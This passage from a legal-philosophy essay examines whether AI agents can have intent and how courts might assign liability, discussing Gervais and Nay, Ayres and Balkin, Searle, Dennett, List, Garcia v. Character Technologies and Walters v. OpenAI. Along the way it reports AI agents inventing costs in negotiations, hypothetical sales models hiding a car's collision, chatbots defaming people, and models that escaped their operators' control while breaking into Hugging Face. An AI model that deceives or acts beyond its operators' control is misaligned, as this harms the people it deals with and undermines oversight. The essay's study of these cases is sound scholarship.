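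In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent was told to keep the cost low, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code. The seller's agent was told to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the rounds allowed. The agents introduced terms that were not in their instructions, opened with extreme offers, and invented budget limits and costs. Gervais and Nay call this strategic misrepresentation and conclude that companies should expect it from agents that negotiate for them.

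They acknowledge that both experiments took place in controlled settings, tested only some features of autonomy, and do not represent all AI systems. They also say the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency.

Fifty trials are also too few to rule out occasional changes of goal. An agent that changed its goal in 6 per cent of cases would have roughly a one in twenty chance of showing no change in 50 trials. Giving up did not count as a change of goal, so an agent could get a perfect score while often failing the task. Gervais and Nay do not name the model or report how often it completed the task at each level of difficulty. With only 50 trials spread over several levels, the surprising success under the worst conditions could be chance.

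Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed the experiments, ran them and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as another example of how far an AI system's work can go beyond its instructions. But it also means that an AI system was the first to judge whether another had kept to its goal.

### What the design stance would have predicted

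Neither experiment compared the intentional stance with a rival description. The design stance provides a simple description of the agent's behavior in the server task. Developers train programming agents by rewarding them for completing the assigned task, and the assignment usually remains in the text the agent reads at each step. Someone who knew only this would expect the agent to stay on the task and try something new after an error, especially since nothing in the test gave it a reason to do anything else.

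The variety of the agent's methods is better evidence that it had an aim. Changing programming language and writing security code by hand have little in common except that either might get the server running. Bennett looked for the same kind of unity in an animal's search for food. To predict the agent's next move, an engineer would probably have to take the intentional stance and ask what could still make the server work. But Gervais and Nay described the moves afterwards and did not try to predict them. They could also have applied Ward and colleagues' test by telling the agent halfway through that someone else had already set up a suitable server. If its aim was a working server, it should then have stopped or at least asked whether to continue.

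The negotiation results are easier to explain without attributing an aim to the model. Advice on bargaining and accounts of real deals are full of high opening offers and claims about tight budgets, and a model trained on them might simply repeat both. The instructions also gave the buyer's agent no budget. If it wrote that it could spend only $80,000, it may have been making up a detail that its role required, as Gemini seemed to do when it played a secret service agent. A better test would give the seller's agent the buyer's accounts and tell the buyer's agent so. The buyer's agent should then stop claiming a tight budget if the claim was a tactic, since it could no longer work, but keep making the claim if it was a stock phrase.

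The results are more useful as a warning to companies. Gervais and Nay argue that such evidence makes it harder for a company to deny the awareness of risk that recklessness requires. A firm that knows its negotiating agent invents costs has been warned, whether the agent is scheming or repeating phrases. However, a published experiment does not prove that a particular firm knew of it, or that the firm's own agent behaved the same way.

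### Three layers and five factors

Gervais and Nay separate three layers of legal questions. The status layer concerns who is a legal person with rights. The attribution layer concerns whose conduct and intent count for a particular rule. The governance layer concerns ways to manage risk and compensate victims, such as insurance, compensation funds and record-keeping requirements. A court can therefore attach consequences to what an AI system does without giving the system any rights.

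Gervais and Nay consider the objection that attributing intent to a system effectively makes it a person. They reply that personhood brings a set of consequences, whereas attribution applies to one legal doctrine at a time. A finding of intent that helps establish liability for a defective product does not make the system capable of committing a crime or owning property. A human or a company also remains responsible. This is a good answer, and close to Sartor's view of software agents.

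Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors for the attribution layer. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what each factor contributes to showing that the system had an aim.

| Factor | What a court would ask | Value as evidence of the system's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far did the system go beyond its instructions? | Some: it suggests that any aim was not simply a human's, but a faulty program can exceed its instructions too |
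| Goal persistence | Did the system adapt to obstacles and keep pursuing an objective? | Strong, if it used varied means |
| Induced reliance | Did its design lead people to trust it or become attached to it? | Little: it mainly shows what the designers wanted |
| Opacity | Is the system's behaviour impossible to explain or reconstruct? | None: it is a reason to make proof easier for victims |
| Deployment context | Did the system work in a risky field or with vulnerable people? | None: it is a reason for stricter duties |

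Mixing these factors could lead a court to find intent where there was only a fault. Suppose a homework app for children speaks as a friendly owl, and a fault nobody can trace makes it give wrong answers at random. Children trust it, its errors are unexplained, its users are vulnerable, and nobody told it to give wrong answers. The app satisfies at least three of the factors and arguably a fourth, but it is not trying to mislead anyone.

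Gervais and Nay would reply that the factors are not meant to establish intent in any deep sense, and that a system might meet the threshold in tort law but not in criminal law. They also think vulnerable users justify a lower threshold. But if a statute prohibits only *intentional* deception of children, the legislature has left accidents to other rules, and a court that lowers the threshold because the users are children is rewriting the statute. It would be clearer to use the first two factors to decide whether the system had an aim, and the other three to decide how careful its developer had to be and who bears the burden of proof.

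Opacity does support one practical proposal from Gervais and Nay, which is to let a court draw an inference against a company that controls a system but cannot explain what the system did. This would counteract the incentive that California's deception clause gives developers to investigate slowly. The inference should depend on whether the company kept proper records and ran reasonable tests, because an honest investigation can also fail to find an explanation.

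In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, recommend using the framework's five factors to organise claims, defences and requests for evidence. But they similarly point out that the factors are not part of any recognised legal test.

### Where a company's intent comes from

Corporations are the most important precedent for the proposal because courts convict them of crimes that require intent even though they have no minds. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The Court attributed to the railway the intent of the human managers who had arranged the rebates.

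Courts have sometimes gone further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had not reported a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made using several cheques at once. The appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew, so the bank could be found to know something that no single employee did. This is a better parallel for AI, but each piece of knowledge still belonged to a person. Other courts have been reluctant to combine the knowledge of innocent employees into an intent to defraud.

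If a model lies about a used car when its owner and developer both wanted an honest sale, there is no human intent to deceive for the law to rely on. Gervais and Nay answer that the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". They compare it to an employee whose conduct the law attributes to an employer. As an example, they cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, so the company could not rely on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what others post.

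The answer settles who should pay, but not where the intent comes from. The court in *Anderson* decided whose expression the recommendation was, and Gervais and Nay accept that it did not adopt a theory of machine intent. A court that makes an employer pay for an employee's fraud has found that the employee knowingly lied. If a model takes the employee's place, the court must either find that the model knowingly lied or decide that the rule no longer requires a knowing lie, even if the model is called a means.

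The law of agency also fits the comparison less well than Gervais and Nay suggest. They rely heavily on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Its commentary states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is an instrument of the person who uses it. A court could depart from that view, but it would be changing the doctrine.

Many claims are unaffected by this because the victim does not need to prove intent. Lee and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for negligence.

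In criminal law, Gervais and Nay would examine whether the people who released an AI system were reckless, rather than have courts attribute a guilty mind to the machine, since nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They also suggest that legislatures make it an offence to release dangerous systems without adequate controls, even if no harm follows. On this point they agree with Dennett that having aims is not enough for guilt. But their proposal therefore relies on a human state of mind where intent matters most.

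### What the court decided in Garcia

Gervais and Nay present *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, as a demonstration that their approach works. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent months in intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to artificial characters. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they could support her claims.

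The defendants argued that the chatbots' words were speech protected by the US Constitution. At that stage, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech. The defendants also argued that the app was a service, so the strict rules on defective products did not apply. The judge treated it as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas in the conversations. She also held that the defendants had a duty to take precautions because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

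According to Gervais and Nay, the court focused on the chatbot's behaviour and on foreseeable harm, and did not regard the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. They are broadly right about behaviour and foreseeable harm, although they sometimes describe as findings what the judge only assumed to be true. Their claim about consciousness is misleading, because the order never discusses the subject. The closest it comes is a footnote stating that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights. Gervais and Nay themselves warn against reading too much into the case, and Lee and colleagues note that the court did not adopt a general doctrine of artificial intentionality.

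The parts of the order that involve mental states offer a better test of the proposal. Garcia accused Google of aiding Character Technologies, a claim that required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The judge thought Google might have known that the product was defective because its employees had studied the dangers of the technology. This is the ordinary way of attributing knowledge to a corporation, through the people who work for it.

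Another claim relied on a Florida statute against anyone who "intentionally" simulates sexual activity live online when they know, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching. The chatbot had produced the messages without any human choosing them. A court following Gervais and Nay would have asked whether to treat the chatbot's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the company. The judge allowed the claim to continue without asking whose intent was relevant, because the parties had barely argued whether the messages counted as simulated sexual activity. Eric Goldman objected in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that the judge had not considered how the defendants could have had the required state of mind.

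Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress required intentional or reckless conduct, but it did not settle the matter either. The judge dismissed it because the alleged conduct was not legally outrageous enough and was not directed at Garcia herself.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. The agreement also covered other families' lawsuits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The settlement did not resolve whose intent could satisfy the Florida statute when a chatbot wrote the messages.

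## Ayres and Balkin's case for rules that need no machine intent

If the law stopped requiring intent when a chatbot writes the messages, a court would not have to decide whose intent matters. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, come close to proposing this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They hold that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, and they fear that laws requiring intention might leave nobody liable for the harm these programs cause. They want courts to judge the people and companies behind a program by what reasonable people would have done.

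### Ascribed intent and objective standards

Ayres and Balkin barely defend their premise that AI programs lack intentions. They describe a language model as a prediction model that generates text on request, and add that today's programs exercise neither individual autonomy nor political liberty. An interpretationist could accept both points and still attribute aims to the model if doing so predicted its behaviour well enough. But Ayres and Balkin's proposal does not require them to win this dispute, because a defendant can exploit the doubt as long as courts are unsure whether programs have intentions.

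Ayres and Balkin think that people should not get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Their concern makes most sense when a company replaces an employee with a program. If an employee lies to a customer to make a sale, the company is usually liable. If a program gives the same false answer and the law holds that programs cannot lie, the company escapes liability because it used a program.

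Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Under the first, courts would ascribe intent to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is an objective standard, which compares conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what the actor was thinking. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, it would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use a program. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, as it does of trustees, that higher standard would also apply to AI.

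The precedent Ayres and Balkin cite for ascribing intent is narrower than their proposal. It is the tort rule that treats a result as intended if the actor *knew* it was substantially certain to follow. Their presumption covers foreseeable results, even quite unlikely ones. The tort rule also requires knowledge, which on their own premise a program lacks. The presumption would even treat Ashton's commuter as intending a crash, because she foresees a small risk of one whenever she drives to work.

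Ayres and Balkin's better argument for the objective standard starts from why the law considers states of mind at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take their words. Otherwise, people unsure of what counted as a threat would censor themselves out of fear. A program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no liberty to protect. A Munich court reasoned similarly in 2026 when, according to Security Management, it denied free speech protection to Google's AI-generated search summaries because an algorithm produced them.

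However, the company that pays the damages can be deterred even if the program can't. A developer facing many claims from politicians might make its model refuse all questions about politicians, including ones it would have answered correctly. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' interests but reply only that the law does not protect a malicious speaker just because others want to hear him. This reply does not address the user whose harmless question goes unanswered. Their standard of reasonable care reduces this problem, since a careful developer would not have to pay for every mistake.

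### A false list of crimes

In Ayres and Balkin's main example, a user asks a language model to list someone's crimes, and the model invents some. Suppose the accused person is a senator. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the court considers only the model's state of mind, and the model has none, the senator must lose.

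Presuming that the model intended the foreseeable consequences would not solve her problem, because that would establish an intention to damage her reputation, while actual malice concerns what the publisher believed about the statement's truth. A journalist who wants to ruin a senator but checks every fact before publishing does not act with actual malice.

Ayres and Balkin therefore apply the objective standard to this example and compare the model to a badly designed product. The developer would be liable for carelessness in choosing the training text, testing the model, filtering its output or correcting known problems. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design. Users would have duties too, and a user who set out to obtain damaging claims about the senator, true or not, and then published them would have acted with actual malice.

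When Ayres and Balkin wrote, a similar case was pending. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was false. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover (Tedone 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

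To decide fault, the court examined OpenAI's care and knowledge, not ChatGPT's. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent facts. Goldman (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court said this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The court also found no actual malice, since OpenAI's expert described great efforts to reduce such errors and Walters did not rebut him.

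The court was able to decide the case despite the lack of machine intent, but its ruling gives some support to Ayres and Balkin's fear. Goldman thinks the ruling implies that taking steps against invented facts always rules out actual malice. He adds that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which courts will judge its care. Public figures might then almost never win against a leading developer. Ayres and Balkin would have required Walters to prove only a lack of reasonable care. He would probably have lost anyway, because he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

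The Regional Court of Munich reached the opposite result without examining anyone's state of mind, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026). Google's summaries had tied two publishers to scams, although none of the linked sources did so. The court treated these claims as Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop spreading them. It rejected the argument that users could have checked the links. Google has said it will appeal.

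### When everyone was careful

Ayres and Balkin's standard is less clear when the people who make and use a program did nothing wrong. In the used-car sale, suppose the owner asked for honesty, the developer took every reasonable precaution, and the model still denied the collision. The owner would generally have to pay for a human employee's lie, however carefully he had chosen and supervised the employee. If the law requires only reasonable care from the owner and developer, the buyer gets nothing, and the owner has reduced his liability by using AI.

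A court could avoid this by applying the standard to the program's conduct. No reasonable seller who had read the repair bill would have said there had been no accidents, so the owner would have to pay. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with principals, who answer for what their agents do, supports this reading. But they also write that holding AI agents to objective standards means holding the people who use them to standards of reasonable care. The two readings give opposite results whenever the people were careful but the program's conduct was unreasonable. The court should prefer the first reading, because it preserves the duty a human seller would have created.

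Ayres and Balkin cite a bill, introduced in the US Senate in December 2023, that offers a compromise for financial markets. It would remove the mental element from some violations of securities law and make people liable unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the violations. In effect, this is a negligence rule that requires defendants to prove they took care. A similar rule for defamation would have helped Walters, because OpenAI would have had to show what a careful developer does.

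### The case for calling machine intent a metaphor

If models have no intentions, a finding that one meant to deceive is false, however useful it may be. The best-known argument that they have none comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in a story and some questions, written in Chinese. He follows the rules and produces answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese.

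Some critics replied that the whole system, including the rule book and the scraps of paper, understands the story even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know what the story was about.

The thought experiment directly challenges Dennett's criterion. An outside observer could predict the answers very well by assuming that their writer understood the story and wanted to answer correctly. If Searle is right, that assumption is false, however accurate the predictions are.

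Searle also explained that such talk comes naturally because tools are extensions of our purposes, as when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Philosophers distinguish *original* intentionality, which a thought has in its own right, from *derived* intentionality, which a thing has only because people designed it or use it in a certain way. A shopping list, for example, is about eggs because somebody wants eggs. According to *Searle*, a set of SIUE lecture notes, a chess computer has at most derived intentionality, which depends on that of its programmers. If the same is true of a language model, an investigator who finds an intention in its behaviour should trace it to the person it came from.

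Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review research on why people see intentions where there are none. People who watch triangles and circles move on a screen describe chases and quarrels. One explanation is that our ancestors lost little by mistaking a bush for a predator, but a great deal by mistaking a predator for a bush. Freire and colleagues compare sensing a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and point out that more convincing conversation may only strengthen the illusion. They regard the intentional stance as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implications, and find no strong evidence that language models really have the intentionality we attribute to them.

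In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016), Neil Richards, a lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, warn against the "android fallacy", the idea that robots are just like people. They say lawyers usually approach new technology through metaphors, and that choosing the wrong one for robots could be disastrous. In the car sale, an investigator who concentrates on the model's intent may never ask who set its sales targets or why nobody read its messages.

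### Patterns, evidence and fictions

Dennett would first answer Searle by appealing to real patterns. If assuming that the room understands reliably predicts its answers, an observer who didn't assume this would miss a real regularity. Dennett also denied that humans have original intentionality. Natural selection shaped our brains without having any purposes, so our own purposes are derived too, but still real. A model's purposes could therefore also be derived and still be real, though this does not prove that a model has any.

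If the model's owner and developer both wanted an honest sale, it is also hard to say whose purpose the model would be carrying out. The people who wrote its training text may have supplied the phrase "no accidents", but they knew nothing about the car.

Freire and colleagues are right that using mental vocabulary proves nothing about a machine. But their description of the stance fits Dennett's 1971 paper better than his later work, and some of the research they discuss offers evidence beyond vocabulary. They report a study of a model that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the position on the board, and when the experimenters altered the record, the model's behaviour changed. A state that tracks the world and affects what the model does is at least similar to a belief. Freire and colleagues caution that a network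 does not always use the information researchers can read from it.

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the Munich philosopher Christian List takes a position between Dennett and the sceptics. He thinks that defining agency by interpretation leaves too much to the interpreter, so he treats explanatory success as evidence of agency instead. A driving licence, for example, is evidence that its owner can drive, but the ability does not consist in having the licence. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they do not think gravity is merely the success of that explanation.

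List argues that one system can have several correct descriptions. He is answering the objection that AI systems are really just mechanisms, even if treating them as agents is a useful heuristic. A voter is a collection of cells, but we still need her preferences to explain her vote. Similarly, describing a model's calculations does not rule out describing its goals, provided that the goals help to explain what it does.

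List also requires that the agent's mental states make a difference to its actions. On his account, an intention causes an act if the agent would not have acted without the intention and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. A regulator runs a similar test when she guarantees the sale and sees whether the false statements stop. List excludes chess computers and thermostats because we can explain them at least as simply without treating them as agents. He is stricter here than Dennett, who counted Deep Blue as an intentional system.

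Searle would not be persuaded, since he could say that the rules already explain everything the room does. But List's version suits the law better than either Dennett's or Searle's, because courts, like List, treat behaviour as fallible evidence of a state of mind. A court could accept that a model's conduct strongly suggests an aim and still change its view when an engineer shows that a stock phrase explains the conduct. List also separates agency from blame. He thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack even though some can choose what to do.

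Even if the metaphor objection is correct, a legislature can give a fiction legal effect. Ayres and Balkin themselves use such a fiction when they ascribe intentions to programs that they think have none. Courts have long attributed guilty minds to corporations despite philosophical objections, and defenders say this usefully separates blameworthy companies from blameless ones. A fiction about programs would lose this use if courts presumed that every program intended every foreseeable result, because a model that hid a collision and a model that misread the bill would then be equally guilty.

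### What rules about outcomes lose

Suppose two models sell damaged cars and both tell the buyer that there have been no accidents. One relied on a forged inspection report. The other had read the repair bill and left it out because the buyer would not have bought the car otherwise. Both buyers lose the same amount, so a rule based on outcomes works well for compensating them. But fraud requires knowledge of the falsehood, or at least indifference to the truth, and an intention that someone rely on it. A rule that ignores knowledge and intention cannot justify treating the second case more severely. Better inspection reports would correct only the first model, and the rule does not direct anyone to find out which model will deceive the next buyer.

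The distinction also matters to anyone who wants an AI agent to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal orders, and that the law should require developers to design them that way. Earlier proposals usually assumed that programmers must translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because models can read statutes and reason about them.

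O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on the agent itself. They call an entity that can act and owe duties in law a "legal actor", and it need not have any rights. Young children, by contrast, have many rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that AI systems are mere tools by imagining a knife that can perceive that someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. They think it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. Ayres and Balkin would place the duty on the knife's maker and owner. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep those people responsible too, but fear that an agent with no duties of its own could take over an official's job without the official's legal obligations.

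An agent can follow a law against fraud only if somebody can say what would count as fraud by an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues first argue that many of the mental states in law are functional. An intention, for example, may largely consist of a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it, and a system could have that without any experiences. They then set the philosophical question aside and ask which way of attributing mental states would best protect life, liberty and the rule of law. The table shows how the kinds of evidence they suggest apply to the car sale and where each is weakest.

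| Evidence | What it might show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information given to the model | The repair bill was in the file, so the model "knew" about the collision | The model may not have used that page |
| Instructions and training | The owner asked for a sale, and the developer rewarded completed sales | It is harder to explain an act that the owner and developer had both forbidden |
| The model's written reasoning | It wrote that mentioning the bill would lose the buyer | The reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer |
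| Study of the model's internal workings | It represented the buyer as likely to be misled | Researchers cannot yet do this reliably |

O'Keefe and colleagues would let judges or jurors weigh all of this together, much as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes for corporations. That is sensible for unusual cases, but two juries could read the same records and disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues expect many cases to be obvious. If an agent repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its principal, they think almost everyone would agree that it intended to get the money. The repeated attempts are good evidence, especially if the agent changes its approach when one fails. O'Keefe and colleagues add that it is hard to describe this without words of intent, but people have the same difficulty describing moving triangles, which have no intentions.

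A lawsuit in Delaware illustrates the risk of relying on an AI system's output about itself. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because its AI products allegedly made up crimes and accusations of sexual assault against him. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), he alleges that the AI's own output said it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google replied that Starbuck could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its account of what it had done.

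In July 2026 the judge let the case continue because, at that stage, she had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice, which relies on the chatbot's alleged statements incriminating Google, its maker. At trial, such statements would need support from Google's own records, because a system that generates a false criminal conviction can also generate a false number of users or a false reason for its own conduct.

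### An offence with an asterisk

O'Keefe and colleagues also propose a fallback in case all these methods fail. The Model Penal Code makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. An agent that never made false or misleading written statements to obtain property would never break this law, whatever its mental state. For an agent that did make one, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. If so, the agent would have committed a "deceptive business practice*", with the asterisk distinguishing this from the human offence, which requires a guilty mind.

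Never making a misleading statement works well as a design goal, because developers can train an agent to meet it without a theory of the agent's mind. It would be a harsh test of past conduct, because the model that trusted a forged report would fail. That model would pass the reasonable-person test, but the one that had read the repair bill would not. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a separate criminal code for agents, which would drop some mental elements or replace them with objective ones.

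The offence still has a mental element despite the asterisk, because it covers only statements that an agent makes while *attempting* to obtain property, and an attempt has an aim. If someone has told a model to sell a car, the instruction supplies the aim, and nobody has to look inside the model. The aim is harder to establish when an agent starts to collect money without instructions. A legislature could cover that case by prohibiting any misleading statement that results in a payment, but it would have to keep the reasonable-person test to avoid punishing honest mistakes.

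### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that would make developers pay for the worst harms "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The bill treats developing the most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that courts already apply to blasting with explosives. It would cover developers that have conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and only harms that involve at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

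If a drug-dosing AI confused two units and killed 60 patients in one month and 50 in another, California's law might require an official to ask whether a human who did this would be a murderer. Under the model bill, the deaths count together because they fall within twelve months, and the developer is liable once the victims' families prove that the AI caused them. If one company built the AI and another modified it, both could be liable for the whole amount, provided both qualify as frontier developers. The hospitals would be exempt from this liability but could still face ordinary negligence claims.

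The bill would also bar a developer from arguing in its defence that its model acted autonomously or had understanding or intent. A developer might otherwise want to prove that its model had formed its own plan, because in ordinary tort law a deliberate act by an independent person can break the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The bill also denies models legal personhood, so a developer could not shift liability to the model.

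These provisions achieve what Ayres and Balkin want without requiring victims to show what reasonable care would have been. But a careful developer pays as much as a reckless one, though it should have to pay less often. The threat of liability is also limited by what a company owns, since a disaster can cost more than the company is worth and the bill does not require insurance. A developer that reached dangerous capabilities with less computing power would escape liability under the bill altogether, as would anyone who caused smaller losses, including the seller of the car. The bill expressly preserves other claims, including fraud, but a buyer who sued for fraud would again face the question of what the model knew and wanted.

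### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose a framework that also covers small harms. They model it on medieval English law on animals, which did not require a theory of what a wolf intended. Weinstock explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that they classify AI agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far someone controls them and can answer for them. The table combines his examples with those in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*.

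| Type | Danger | Example | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low, with an owner | An airline's chatbot offers a discount by mistake | The owner |
| Pit bull | High, with an owner | A system helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | The owner, under closer regulation |
| Fox | Low, without an owner | An agent spreads rumours about a programmer who rejected its code | Usually nobody, unless a creator was malicious or extremely careless |
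| Wolf | High, without an owner | An agent empties people's cryptocurrency accounts | Perhaps an insurance pool or a compensation fund |

The car-selling model is like a Pomeranian, one of the less dangerous agents, so its owner would pay the buyer and neither of them would have to argue about the model's intentions. For more dangerous agents, Weinstock proposes a digital "collar" that identifies the owner and what the agent has permission to do. A bank could then block agents without a collar from its website.

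The category of domestication combines being under control with having a known owner, and an agent can have a known owner without being under control. Harvard Magazine presents the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario because they surprised the people who ran them. The models were out of control, but everyone knew whose they were. A regulator should treat an agent like that as an escaped pit bull, since the owner can still pay. Otherwise a company could improve its legal position by losing control of its agents.

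True wolves are also a problem for strict liability. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines, including strict liability and negligence. All five fail when nobody can identify a developer or deployer to hold responsible. Rajagopalan's remedy resembles the collar but goes further, with registration, proof that someone can pay, and a way to suspend the agent.

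Weinstock also suggests that untraceable agents might one day need something like incorporation so that victims could sue them. Rajagopalan objects that personhood alone would give victims a defendant to name, but no assets to collect and no representative to question. The model bill would forbid granting agents personhood.

Animal law takes some account of dispositions. Under the traditional common law rule, a dog's owner was liable for a bite if he already knew the dog was inclined to bite, while a wolf's keeper was liable whatever he knew. The court judged the dog's inclination by what it had done before, and did not ask whether it had meant to hurt anyone. A seller who had seen his model lie to three earlier buyers would be in much the same position as an owner whose dog had already bitten someone.
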